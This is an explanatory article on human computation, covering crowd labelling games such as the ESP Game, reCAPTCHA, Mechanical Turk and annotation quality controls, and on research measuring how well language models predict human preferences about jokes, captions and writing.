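# Human computation: crowd judgements, their quality, and their use in training AI

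## What human computation is and how it works

In human computation, a computer program passes some of its steps to people and uses their answers as the results. People take the steps that machines do badly, such as naming what a photograph shows or choosing the funnier of two captions. The program picks the question, sends it to somebody, stores the answer and combines it with other people's. Quinn and Bederson, in the survey *Human Computation* (2011), trace the modern use of the term to the 2005 doctoral thesis of Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote of "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve".

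The practice is much older than the term. Before tabulating machines, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Law and von Ahn, in the textbook *Human Computation* (2011), recount how three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and how the Mathematical Tables Project of 1938 employed more than 450 people with no training in mathematics. The leader of such a project broke a formula into simple sums and wrote a sheet of instructions for each one. Sometimes two people did the same sum and a third compared their results. Machines now do the sums, and a program assigns people work that is mostly seeing, reading and judging.

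### The basic terms

A picture library might have 10,000 photographs with no captions. A search for "dog" would find nothing, because the software would have no text to match. Each photograph is an *item*. Anyone who looks at an item and records a judgement about it is an *annotator*, whether a paid worker, a volunteer, a game player or an expert. The recorded judgement is a *label*, which can be a word such as "dog", a score, or a yes or no.

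Some questions are hard to ask about one item at a time. If the library wants its most beautiful dog picture for a poster, it can show annotators two pictures and ask which is more beautiful. This judgement is called a *pairwise comparison*. Marks out of ten are less reliable, because two annotators may give different marks to pictures they find equally beautiful. Von Ahn's group built a game, Matchin, that collects such comparisons.

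*Ground truth* is the answer that somebody treats as correct when scoring labels, annotators or software. A careful second look can usually establish whether a photograph contains a dog, but it is much less clear what could establish whether the photograph is beautiful.

The library can use its labels directly for search. It can also use the photographs and their labels as *training data*, the examples from which a program learns. The program adjusts itself until it gives the label "dog" to pictures of dogs, including pictures that no annotator has seen. According to *The Player*, a Smithsonian Magazine article about von Ahn's work, training programs this way excited researchers more than the prospect of getting people to do dull chores.

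### Crowdsourcing, citizen science and hired work

The journalist Jeff Howe coined "crowdsourcing" for taking a job that an employee would normally do and offering it to a large, undefined group through an open call. Quinn and Bederson say that crowdsourcing replaces regular workers with members of the public, whereas human computation replaces a computer with people. Translation can be both, since professional translators and software already do it. But a single translator answering the requests sent to an automated service would be doing human computation without a crowd. Law and von Ahn likewise count systems as human computation even when their workers were recruited through résumés and interviews.

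Law and von Ahn distinguish human computation from looser forms of online collaboration by its explicit control. The system specifies what people process, who does it and how, whereas looser forms leave much of this to the participants. They admit that control comes in degrees. Quinn and Bederson exclude Wikipedia despite its many rules, chiefly because its contributors choose which articles to write. An annotator in the picture library may skip a photograph but does not decide what kind of work the library needs.

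Citizen science, in which non-scientists collect or interpret data for research, is named for its purpose, and only some of it is human computation. Galaxy Zoo, whose more than 200,000 volunteers have classified galaxies over 100 million times, is both. Someone who lends a home computer's idle processor to the search for alien radio signals is also helping science, but the processor does all the computing. A volunteer who only carries a sensor isn't doing human computation either.

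Human computation differs from ordinary outsourcing in who organises the work. When a firm sends a recording to a transcription agency, the agency decides how to produce the transcript. A human computation system would itself cut the recording into short clips, send each clip to one or more people, compare what they typed and join the pieces.

### The ESP Game

The best-known early system is the ESP Game, which went online in August 2003. Its name is short for extrasensory perception. As von Ahn and Dabbish, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), describe it, a round goes like this:

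1. A player logs in. The server waits for the next half-minute mark and then pairs the waiting players at random, so that friends cannot arrange to meet by logging in together.
2. Both partners see the same image. They cannot communicate, and neither sees what the other types.
3. Each types one guess after another. As soon as the same word appears in both lists, the pair scores and moves on. In the paper's example one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", which is a match.
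4. The pair has two and a half minutes for up to 15 images, with a large bonus for finishing all of them. They can skip a hard image only if both press the pass button.

The word both partners type becomes a label for the image. Players are told to think like each other, not to describe the image, but because the image is the only thing they have in common, the easiest way to think alike is to type what is in it.

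A match between strangers counts as evidence because two players who guess independently rarely make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player guesses "dog" for 60% of photographs that contain a dog and for 1% of those that do not. One player's "dog" is then 60 times as likely if the photograph contains a dog. Two players guessing independently will both type "dog" for 36% of the dog photographs (0.6 × 0.6) and for 0.01% of the others (0.01 × 0.01), so a match is 3,600 times as likely if the photograph contains a dog.

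That calculation assumes that players choose their words independently. If many players agreed on a website to type "a" for every picture, they would match constantly and their matches would be worthless. Random pairing makes this harder, and the server also refuses to pair two players with the same internet address. A sudden fall in the average time to a match is a sign of collusion, and the server can respond by replacing live partners with recorded moves from earlier games.

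Honest strangers can also make the same mistake. One photograph in the paper has the labels "dog", "leash", "German", "shepard", "standing" and "canine". Two people had misspelt "shepherd" the same way, and the misspelling went into the database.

Without a further rule, pair after pair would match on "dog" and add nothing new to the picture's labels. The game prevents this with *taboo words*. Once a pair has agreed on a word, it appears beside the image the next time the image comes up, and players may not type that word, its singular or plural, or any phrase containing it. The game displays up to six such words. Later pairs must use other words, such as "leash" or "standing", so the image gains more labels, and more specific ones. When pairs keep passing on an image, the server retires it, then brings it back some months later in case the language has changed. The designers could also require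 several pairs to agree before a label counts, but the version in the paper required only one.

Later descriptions of the game add *test images*, which already have good labels. The server mixes them in with the other images and keeps a player's guesses only if that player does well on the test images. This checks the player, in addition to the check that matching provides on each word. Such items are generally called *gold questions*, and nearly every system of this kind uses some version of them.

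The labels did well when von Ahn and Dabbish tested them. They searched the collection for ten randomly chosen labels, and every image returned made sense. They asked 15 people who had not played during the trial to describe 20 images in six words each. For every image, these descriptions included at least five of the game's six labels. Another 15 people judged that, on average, 5.1 of the six labels would be useful in describing the image and only about 0.1 had nothing to do with it. The tests were small, and the participants were aged 20 to 25. The 20 images came from the 1,023 that had more than five labels at the time, so the two studies with participants did not cover the many images with only one or two labels.

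### How far the game could go

Von Ahn's interest in games was partly a matter of arithmetic. The abstract of his 2007 talk, *Human Computation*, puts the building of the Empire State Building at 7 million human-hours and the world's computer solitaire at billions of human-hours a year. The ESP Game paper has a calculation in the same spirit. A pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. Five thousand people playing around the clock make 2,500 pairs, so:

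- 2,500 × 3.89 = 9,725 labels a minute
- 9,725 × 1,440 minutes = about 14 million labels a day
- 425 million images ÷ 14 million = a little over 30 days

Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that in 31 days, 5,000 players could give one label to each of the 425 million images then in Google's index. They did not think 5,000 was many, because they had recently counted 107,000 people playing on Yahoo! Games alone on a weekday afternoon.

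The arithmetic is correct, and the rate per pair came from real play, but the figure of 5,000 players is uncertain. In its first four months the game attracted 13,630 people, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. The imagined 5,000 players would have produced that many labels in just over two hours. At 3.89 labels a minute per pair, the real output corresponds to about two pairs playing at any given moment. The game grew, and Google licensed it in 2006 for its own Image Labeler. By July 2008 some 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels, about an eighth of what the paper had projected for a single month.

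A label like "dog" also leaves out where the dog is in the picture, which would be useful information for a program learning to recognise dogs. Von Ahn, Liu and Blum, in *Peekaboom* (2006), presented a second game to find out which pixels belong to which object. One player sees a photograph and a word taken from the ESP Game, while the partner starts with a blank screen. Each click by the first player uncovers a small circle of the photograph, and the partner tries to guess the word. Points depend on a correct guess, so a player whose word is "dog" has good reason to uncover the dog and not the car next to it. The combined clicks from many rounds trace the object's outline.

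### reCAPTCHA: work as a by-product

Most useful tasks are not fun enough to turn into games. reCAPTCHA instead attached the work to something people already had to do. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, typically by asking visitors to type distorted random characters. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues replaced those characters with words from scanned books and newspapers.

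Two text-recognition programs first read each page. If they disagree about a word, or if it is missing from the dictionary, it goes to people. A visitor then sees two distorted words in random order, the unknown word ("morning" in the paper's example) and a control word whose spelling is already known ("overlooks"). Typing "overlooks" correctly lets the visitor through and makes their answer for "morning" credible. The control word is a gold question, and because the visitor cannot tell which word it is, it is safest to read both.

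The system chose each word's spelling by vote. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two people who typed "morning" were therefore enough if one program had also read the word that way, but three had to agree if both programs had misread it. Two people's answers were enough for 68% of the words. The system discarded a word as unreadable if six visitors gave up on it before any spelling had won.

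This procedure got 99.1% of the words right on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive (24,080 words), compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. Von Ahn and colleagues measured accuracy against a transcription by two professionals, which contained 189 mistakes, almost as many as the 216 they found in reCAPTCHA's output. They found the transcription's mistakes by rechecking the places where it differed from reCAPTCHA's output, so any word that both got wrong in the same way would have counted as correct.

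In its first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of these tests and deciphered over 440 million words, equivalent to about 17,600 books. Most of these people did not know they were transcribing anything.

### Mechanical Turk: work by the task

The third way to get the work done is to pay for it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which ran from 2005 to September 2026, was for years the standard example of a microtask marketplace, a website where people do very small jobs for very small fees. Its name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

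The customer, called a *requester*, wrote a short task, such as "Is there a dog in this photograph?". The requester set the fee, the number of different workers who should answer each question and the time allowed, and could restrict the task to workers who had passed a qualifying test. Workers chose tasks from a list and sent in their answers. They were paid for each answer the requester accepted, while each rejection went on their record and could shut them out of later tasks. A program could do the requester's whole part, including posting tasks, fetching the answers and approving them, so for a programmer, putting a question to a worker was much like calling any other piece of software.

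For the picture library, three answers for each of 10,000 photographs, at five cents an answer, cost $1,500, and Amazon's commission of at least 20% brings the total to at least $1,800. Five cents was a realistic price. Law and von Ahn report that 90% of tasks paid less than ten cents and that workers reported earning about two dollars an hour, though later estimates are higher. The same arrangement on a far larger scale produced the labels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs for training and testing vision software.

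Paying workers widens the range of possible tasks, since nobody has to turn them into a game, but it also gives people a reason to answer fast and carelessly. Checking 30,000 answers before paying would use up much of the time that hiring workers was meant to save. In practice, requesters decide whether to pay based on gold questions and *redundancy*, which means asking several annotators about the same item and seeing who keeps disagreeing with the rest. In Quinn and Bederson's experience with Mechanical Turk, a small number of people produced much of the bad work, so removing a few of them cleaned up a large share of the data.

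## What makes a judgement hard for a machine

Software can do a step badly for different reasons. It may be unable to perceive what matters. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, for example, and no single number indicates a dog. In other cases, nobody can write a program that checks the answer, or even say what a good answer would be. The answer may also depend on whose judgement the question asks for, in which case there is no right answer until someone names the audience. Some tasks present one of these difficulties without the others, though people tend to treat them as one when they say that machines have no taste.

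### Four tasks

Naming the breed of a dog in a photograph is hard for a machine almost entirely because of perception. Kennel clubs publish a written standard for each breed, pedigree papers can settle a dispute, and the answer does not depend on who asks. But a program must be able to find the dog's eyes in the photograph before it can apply a standard that calls for almond-shaped eyes.

Proofreading is easier for a machine in every respect. A manuscript file already consists of letters, and a dictionary catches most misspellings. "There" typed for "their" is harder to catch, because both are real words and the program has to interpret the sentence. A few choices depend on the audience, such as whether to put a comma before the "and" in a list, but naming a style guide settles them.

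Choosing one of forty photographs of a dog for an animal shelter's website involves all three difficulties. The program has to perceive the light and the dog's expression. It can measure sharpness but not whether the dog looks lovable, and the staff may be unable to say what makes it look that way. The person who feeds the dog may also prefer a different picture from the one that catches website visitors' attention.

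Perception seems to matter less for jokes because they are only text, although a program that has no information about how words sound will miss a pun. Specification seems to be a serious obstacle, since few people can explain why one joke is funny and a similar one is not. The audience also matters a great deal, since a joke about depreciation may amuse only accountants.

### How examples solved perception

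Labelled photographs largely removed the difficulty of naming breeds and of other kinds of object recognition. Programmers had spent decades writing rules for finding edges and shapes and combining them into objects. ImageNet, the collection that Mechanical Turk workers labelled, supplied examples instead. Its annual contest gave each program about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including about 120 dog breeds, and then tested it on new ones. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five guesses. In 2012 a neural network, a program with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training, got about 15% of the test photographs wrong, while the runner-up got 26% wrong. By 2015 the winner's error rate was under 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised for the test.

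Perception was the only serious obstacle, so examples were enough, and nobody had to explain which arrangement of pixels makes a husky. The photographs had right answers that did not depend on the annotator.

### The argument from taste

Many people expect choosing a photograph or a joke to remain a human task for longer than other kinds of judgement. They argue that machines cannot take over questions of taste because these have no answer that a program can check, and because the criteria cannot be fully stated and vary from one audience to another.

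Checkable answers matter because a program that can check its own attempts can make millions of them and learn from the ones that work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes as a law that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. Solving a sudoku has nearly all of these properties, but writing a joke lacks the first, because people do not agree on which jokes are good.

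A program can't check whether a joke is funny, but it can easily check which of two jokes got more upvotes, and it can train to predict that. A new joke has no votes yet, so the program must rely on its prediction, which may be based on features that merely correlate with quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this with pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models, which learn to predict the output people prefer, chose correctly only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Models that reasoned in writing before choosing did markedly better, so the result is stronger evidence against standard reward models than against prediction in general.

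The premise about unstated criteria has a long history in philosophy. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge *tacit*. A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished this bodily knowledge from *collective tacit knowledge*, which belongs to a social group and which people acquire by taking part in it. Knowing what counts as a fresh joke this year is plausibly collective tacit knowledge. Any written rule for it soon goes out of date because the group's standards keep changing.

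Machines learned to recognise huskies even though the knowledge involved is tacit. Tacit knowledge stops a programmer who has to write rules, but it is much less of an obstacle for a program that learns from examples, provided people can supply enough of them. What Collins calls collective tacit knowledge is harder to learn this way, because norms change and the examples become outdated.

People's tastes differ, and how much depends on what they are judging. For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 young women in Vienna rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then repeat the ratings a week later so that lasting preferences could be separated from inconsistency. The researchers split the variation in the ratings into shared taste, where some pictures were more popular with everybody, and private taste, where particular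 women liked particular pictures. Among the women who followed their own taste, the shared part for paintings was 0.46 and the private part 1.34, so private taste made up about 74% of the two combined. For faces it made up about 36%. Another way of counting gives 79% and 44%, and the paper's summary figures are 75% and 40%. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* likewise found that preferences were most personal for abstract images and less so for faces, and that people agreed most about scenes.

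Even so, a crowd's average rating can be predictable when individual ratings are not. In the image ratings that *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* analysed, two people's ratings of beauty had an average correlation of only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when the researchers split the participants into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.976, because averaging cancels much of the difference in personal taste. If individuals correlate at 0.4, the averages of two groups of 60 people should correlate at (60 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.4), or about 0.98. So the shelter can reasonably ask which photograph most visitors will prefer, but to find out what one particular visitor will prefer, it may have to ask that visitor.

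### Measuring what words leave out

How far the argument from taste succeeds therefore depends on how much of people's preferences a program can check, how much written criteria can express, and how much only examples can teach. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates all three. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements come from real decisions, such as upvotes, prizes and accepted papers. About 16 million are recorded individually, and the rest as totals of votes, citations, likes and similar responses. The researchers turned the judgements into 42 prediction tasks, such as telling Reddit jokes with many upvotes from jokes with few.

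They compared three predictors. The first used only programs that run fixed checks on a text, such as measuring its length or testing whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, for example that a story should read smoothly aloud, and had a language model score every text on each criterion. The third, which they call the full model, was a language model fine-tuned on the texts and the recorded preferences, so that it could learn whatever distinguished the preferred texts, even if nobody had stated it.

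Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing scores 50%. On joke upvotes, the programs scored 63.4%, the programs and written criteria together 72.1%, and the full model 76.0%. The *verifiability gap* is the gain from adding the written criteria to the programs, here 8.7 points. It is the part of the preference that words can express but a program cannot check. The *articulability gap* is the further gain from using the full model, here 3.9 points. The model learned this part of the preference from examples, and the criteria did not capture it.

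To compare tasks, the researchers divide by the full model's lead over guessing, the recoverable signal. For jokes that is 26.0 points. Programs and criteria together account for 22.1 of them, or 85%, and programs alone for 13.4, or 52%. The same sums for other tasks come out quite differently:

| Task | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share programs and criteria carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
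| Joke upvotes | 63.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 85% |
| Accepted answers to maths questions | 59.1% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 92% |
| Story upvotes | 60.9% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 69.5% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 58% |

The 85% is a share of what the full model could predict, and that model still gets about one pair of jokes in four wrong. The calculation leaves out personal taste and chance.

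Creative writing and peer review had the largest articulability gaps, at 34–39% of the recoverable signal. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and criteria accounted for at least 85% of that signal overall, although individual tasks in mathematics and coding had gaps of up to 26% and 28%. In mathematics, programs that tested whether an answer was correct scored at most 55% at predicting which answer the asker would accept, presumably because a correct proof can still be unhelpful. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For stories the ratio was 1.5.

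### The surprise about jokes

Humour was easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues had expected, at 85% for both joke upvotes and the typical humour task. They had expected it to be one of the hardest fields, as have humorists such as E. B. White, who compared analysing humour to dissecting a frog, which dies in the process. Humour differs from other fields in how little of it a program can check, typically about 30% of the recoverable signal. Joke upvotes, at 52%, are more checkable than most. One of the strongest criteria for jokes, misdirection followed by a reveal, is easy to name but very hard to detect with fixed rules.

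This counts against the premise that criteria of taste cannot be stated, though less than the 85% figure suggests. The strongest criterion was "virality/shareability", which would teach a comedian almost nothing. It probably worked because the language model applying it had been trained on a great deal of text about what spreads online. Spangher and colleagues accept that whether a criterion counts as articulable depends on who reads it. In a side test, they asked the same model whether each joke would do well, without giving it any criteria, and it scored 72.4%, about the same as the programs and the whole list of criteria. The list may have drawn on the model's existing ability to judge jokes as much as it explained how to judge them.

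The features of jokes that the criteria missed were also short-lived. The researchers trained a version of the full model on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. It beat the criteria by 0.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the version trained on all years, while the criteria performed as well as before. Collins's account would predict this for a norm that keeps changing. In peer review, however, the full model's performance hardly declined over time.

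### Whether the gap is real

Much of the paper tries to rule out uninteresting reasons why the full model might beat the criteria, such as the researchers having missed some. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the curve was levelling off at 66.8%. The researchers also used a method from ecology for estimating how many species remain unseen. If the latest round of searching turns up mostly criteria that were already found, and the new ones add little, there is probably not much left to find. Better wording of the criteria added at most 5 points, a better judge added about 3, and more elaborate ways of combining the scores added nothing. Memory of popular texts from the full model's earlier training does not seem to explain the gap either, since the gap was no larger for texts it could have seen there.

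Misleading clues were harder to rule out. A model can learn that certain topics or formats attract votes without learning anything about quality. The researchers listed such features for each task, including 70 for stories, and subtracted the part of the full model's score that these features could predict. On stories the full model fell from 79.2% to 73.7%, still well above the criteria. But it fell to the level of the criteria or below in 10 of the 13 tasks where they tried this, including jokes. They regard those ten results as uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality, since a longer story may also be a better one. That is reasonable, but it leaves only story upvotes and paper citations with a gap that clearly remains under the strictest test. Even for stories, the time of posting and the position in the thread predicted upvotes with a score of 82.9%, higher than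 the full model achieved by reading them. Among stories with a similar position, the gap was about 30% smaller.

In another test, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes. A predictor trained only on these descriptions recovered 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. Most of what the criteria missed about stories can therefore be put into words, but it proved difficult to state in advance as a list of standards.

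The size of every gap also depends on the models. The full model started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by the standards of 2026, and was still improving with more data on some tasks, so a stronger model might widen the gap. The criteria came from language models and from a collection of 53,413 that people had written for other purposes. No specialist wrote any for the study, so an expert's rubric might narrow the gap.

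### Crowds and communities

The gaps tend to grow with the number of people behind a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Editors' picks and prizes left the smallest gaps and crowd votes the largest. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with collective tacit knowledge, since the norms of a large group are harder to write down than those of a jury. They claim only to have ruled out some other explanations for the gap, not to have measured tacit knowledge. The number of people accounts for only about 15% of the differences in the gap between tasks. The type of thing being judged separates the tasks at least as well. The average gap was 30% of the recoverable signal where people judged a whole work, such as a story or a paper, and 13% where they judged an answer to a set problem.

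Judgements can also seem impossible to put into words because standards differ between audiences. One task was to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities for readers and fans of fiction. With a single weighting for all four, programs and criteria scored 60.6% and the full model scored 88.9%, an apparently large articulability gap. When the researchers weighted the same criteria separately for each community, the scores rose to between 69.6% and 83.7%. Most of the moderators' standards could therefore be stated, but they differed between communities. In eight other tasks, fitting each subgroup separately did not close the gap.

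## How well machines predict what people find funny or beautiful

Researchers usually test how well a machine predicts people's preferences by showing it two or more items and counting how often it picks the one that people preferred. The score depends on the machine and on whose preferences are used: those of a magazine's editors, thousands of voters, one player of a card game, or one person rating photographs. Much of the work on humour uses a single contest, which records the choices of both editors and voters.

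### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Readers submit about 6,000 captions, the editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. For several hundred contests, readers have also rated entries online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", with an algorithm choosing which captions each visitor sees. The average ratings rank all the entries. Captions for the same cartoon share a subject, so a program gains less from learning which topics are popular than it would with jokes on Reddit.

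Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 704 of these cartoons into three tasks. In *matching*, a program picks a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which are finalists from other contests. In *quality ranking*, it chooses between a finalist and an entry for the same cartoon that missed the final. In *explanation*, it says in writing why a caption is funny. For a cartoon showing enormous mugs, the finalist was "Can you please pass the cow?" and the rejected caption was "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." Both fit the drawing, so a program cannot rank them just by recognising the mugs.

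Interpreting the drawings was still a serious obstacle at the time. The best program that worked from them matched 62% of captions correctly, compared with 94% for people. To test humour separately, the researchers paid people to describe each cartoon in words, including what was odd about it, and gave the descriptions to language models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, matched 84.5% of captions correctly this way. Judges preferred human-written explanations of the jokes to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time.

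The ranking results depended on who had chosen the better caption. When it was a crowd favourite, people picked it 83.7% of the time and GPT-4 73.3%. When it was an editors' finalist, people picked it 64.6% of the time, GPT-4 68.2%, and a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-3 69.8%.

One control makes the second result less impressive. A smaller model trained only on the captions, with no information about the cartoons, picked the editors' finalist 64.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people did. The captions editors choose evidently have features of wording that a program can learn without understanding the joke. The human scores come from only three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper. Hessel and colleagues point out that these scores are not an upper limit, because one person's taste may differ from that of the editors or the crowd.

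### Training on the crowd's votes

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, focused on the crowd's rankings. Their easier test pairs a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked 1000 to 1009. Their harder test pairs a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. Guessing scores 50% on both. They used 279 contests for training and 100 others for testing.

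They worked on three possible weaknesses. One was perception, since the models again relied on written descriptions of the cartoons. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had made mistakes in 89 of its 379 descriptions. For example, one cartoon showed two snakes, one swallowing an animal like a calf, and GPT-4o described them as a turtle and a snake. People found the mistakes and had the descriptions rewritten.

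Another possible weakness was in understanding the joke. The researchers asked o1-preview, an early model that reasons in writing before it answers, to explain why each caption was funny. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of its explanations captured the joke. The last possible weakness was in knowing what the audience preferred. For this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, 20 pairs for each training cartoon, along with the crowd's choice in each pair.

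In the table, a "prompted" model received instructions and a few solved examples but no further training.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, prompted | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, no explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
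| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning GPT-4o on the crowd's choices, which raised its score on the easier pairs by 15.1 points over prompting it with the explanations. Explanations added 3.0 points to the fine-tuned model's score, and better descriptions added 1.1.

A model can explain a joke without being able to predict whether people will like it, because almost any caption has some point that can be explained even if it isn't very funny. The instructions to o1-preview made this problem worse by calling every caption "the winning caption" and asking why it was funny, so even the caption in 1000th place got a sympathetic explanation.

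Models and experts both did much worse on the harder pairs. Captions ranked 30 and 300 have similar average ratings, so many voters must have preferred the lower-ranked one. The fine-tuned model scored 63.2%, far below the earlier 82.4% but slightly above the experts' average of 61.6%.

The experts were well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected with the contest. The best of them was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper. Zhou and colleagues write in the caption to their results table that the model beat him, but in the text they write that it fell slightly short. The figures support the text, since the model scored lower than the best expert on both tests.

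The difference on the easier test, however, is only 2.9 points, about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The comparison is also inexact. The experts saw the cartoons, while the model read descriptions. The experts judged one easy and one hard pair from each of 50 contests, and their easy pairs always compared the top caption with number 1000. (Fifty pairs cannot produce a score of exactly 85.3%, so the best expert's figure must rest on a different number of answers.) The fine-tuned model seems to have predicted the crowd's judgements about as well as people who know the contest intimately.

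### Asking a model to play a reader

Before fine-tuning the models, Zhou and colleagues tried prompting, which takes less computing. They told the models to imagine being somebody who knows *The New Yorker* well, and wrote nine such personas. These included a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York City reading the magazine, a computer science student who had entered every contest for three years, and Mankoff himself.

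On a subset of 200 easier pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.5% without a persona and 76.5% as the female lawyer, its best role. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the subset is too different from the full test. The gain is six more correct answers out of 200, and the best of nine roles will often beat the starting score by that much through luck. GPT-4o still scored 73.5% when playing Mankoff. Another model, o3-mini, scored 70% without a persona and did worse in all nine roles.

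A persona specifies the audience but gives the model no new evidence of what that audience finds funny, so it helps only if the model has already learned how that audience's taste differs from its usual answers. Models may understand the preferences of particular groups poorly, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but the test can't establish this because nobody had measured what female lawyers in New York find funny. The model might have imitated one quite well and still scored badly.

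Imitating one reader also limits how well a model can predict a crowd's ranking, because the ranking averages many people's ratings and no single reader has the average taste. A perfect imitation of Mankoff would have scored about 85%, and a perfect imitation of a typical expert on the panel about 78%. Fine-tuning avoids this limit because the model learns directly from the crowd's ranking.

### Whose favourite counts as correct

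Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models to work out what is incongruous in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. For comparison, they also tested a professional with long experience of the contest, who correctly answered every matching and ranking question from the benchmark of Hessel and colleagues. On pairs ranked by the crowd, the expert agreed with the voters in only 60% of the easier cases and 40% of the harder ones, and the 40% is worse than guessing.

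Vural and colleagues attribute this to different standards, with experts looking for originality and craft while the crowd prefers jokes that more people can enjoy. The evidence for this is thin, though a cartoon editor would probably agree. The expert belongs to the research team, and each task had only 15 questions, so 60% and 40% correspond to nine and six correct answers. An expert who agreed with the crowd 78% of the time, the average in the study by Zhou and colleagues, would get nine or fewer out of 15 about one time in eleven. The perfect scores also do not show perfect agreement with the editors, because the matching task only involves identifying which caption belongs to a cartoon, and the ranking benchmark includes some captions that the crowd had chosen.

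The models' scores are better evidence because they are based on hundreds of pairs. The largest model that Vural and colleagues trained scored 76.1% on the benchmark built mainly from finalists, while OpenAI's o3 scored 62.9%. On the easier crowd pairs, o3 scored higher, at 69.1% to 62.6%. Which model judges captions better therefore depends on whose choices are treated as correct.

In these studies, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with a particular group. A magazine deciding what to print can reasonably treat its editors' choice as correct, and a website that wants as many laughs as possible can use the crowd's average. In either case, a reader who prefers the other caption isn't wrong. Even experts disagreed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where two experts picked at random chose the same caption in 77% of the easier pairs and 68% of the harder ones. An average expert agreed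 with the crowd about as often as with another expert on the easier pairs, and somewhat less often on the harder ones.

Measured human performance may also depend on which people are tested. Vural and colleagues also tested 21 graduate students from their research group, who agreed with the crowd on 54.7% of the easier pairs and 52.3% of the harder ones. Hessel and colleagues had tested three people, who picked the crowd's favourite 83.7% of the time. The questions were different, and 15 pairs per task is very few, but cultural background may also explain some of the gap, since the research group is mostly in Istanbul and the contest's humour is largely American.

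### Choosing one card out of ten

The caption crowd averages many opinions, whereas *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict individuals' choices. It uses Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players fill in the blank in a sentence with a deliberately tasteless punchline. In the online version, a player sees one sentence and ten punchline cards and picks the funniest. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model judged every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

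Five of the leading models of early 2026 picked the same card as the player in 13–18% of rounds, with Claude the highest. Guessing would get 10%. A simple rule did slightly better than the models, at 19.1%. It picks whichever of the ten cards has won most often in other games and ignores the sentence the card has to complete. A more elaborate predictor, trained on the choices in 84,110 other rounds, got 19.8%.

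It is hard to know how bad 18% is, because only one player judged each round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of players would pick the most popular card in a round and the rest would spread evenly over the other nine, at 8.3% each. Then:

- a program that always picked the most popular card would match the player 25% of the time, and no program without information about the individual player could do better
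- a second player would match the first only 12.5% of the time (0.25² + 9 × 0.083²)

A model that scored 18% in this game would fall well short of the best possible score but would predict a player's choice better than another player could. If the players agreed more, 18% would be a very poor score. To measure how much players agree, the researchers would need several people to judge the same ten cards.

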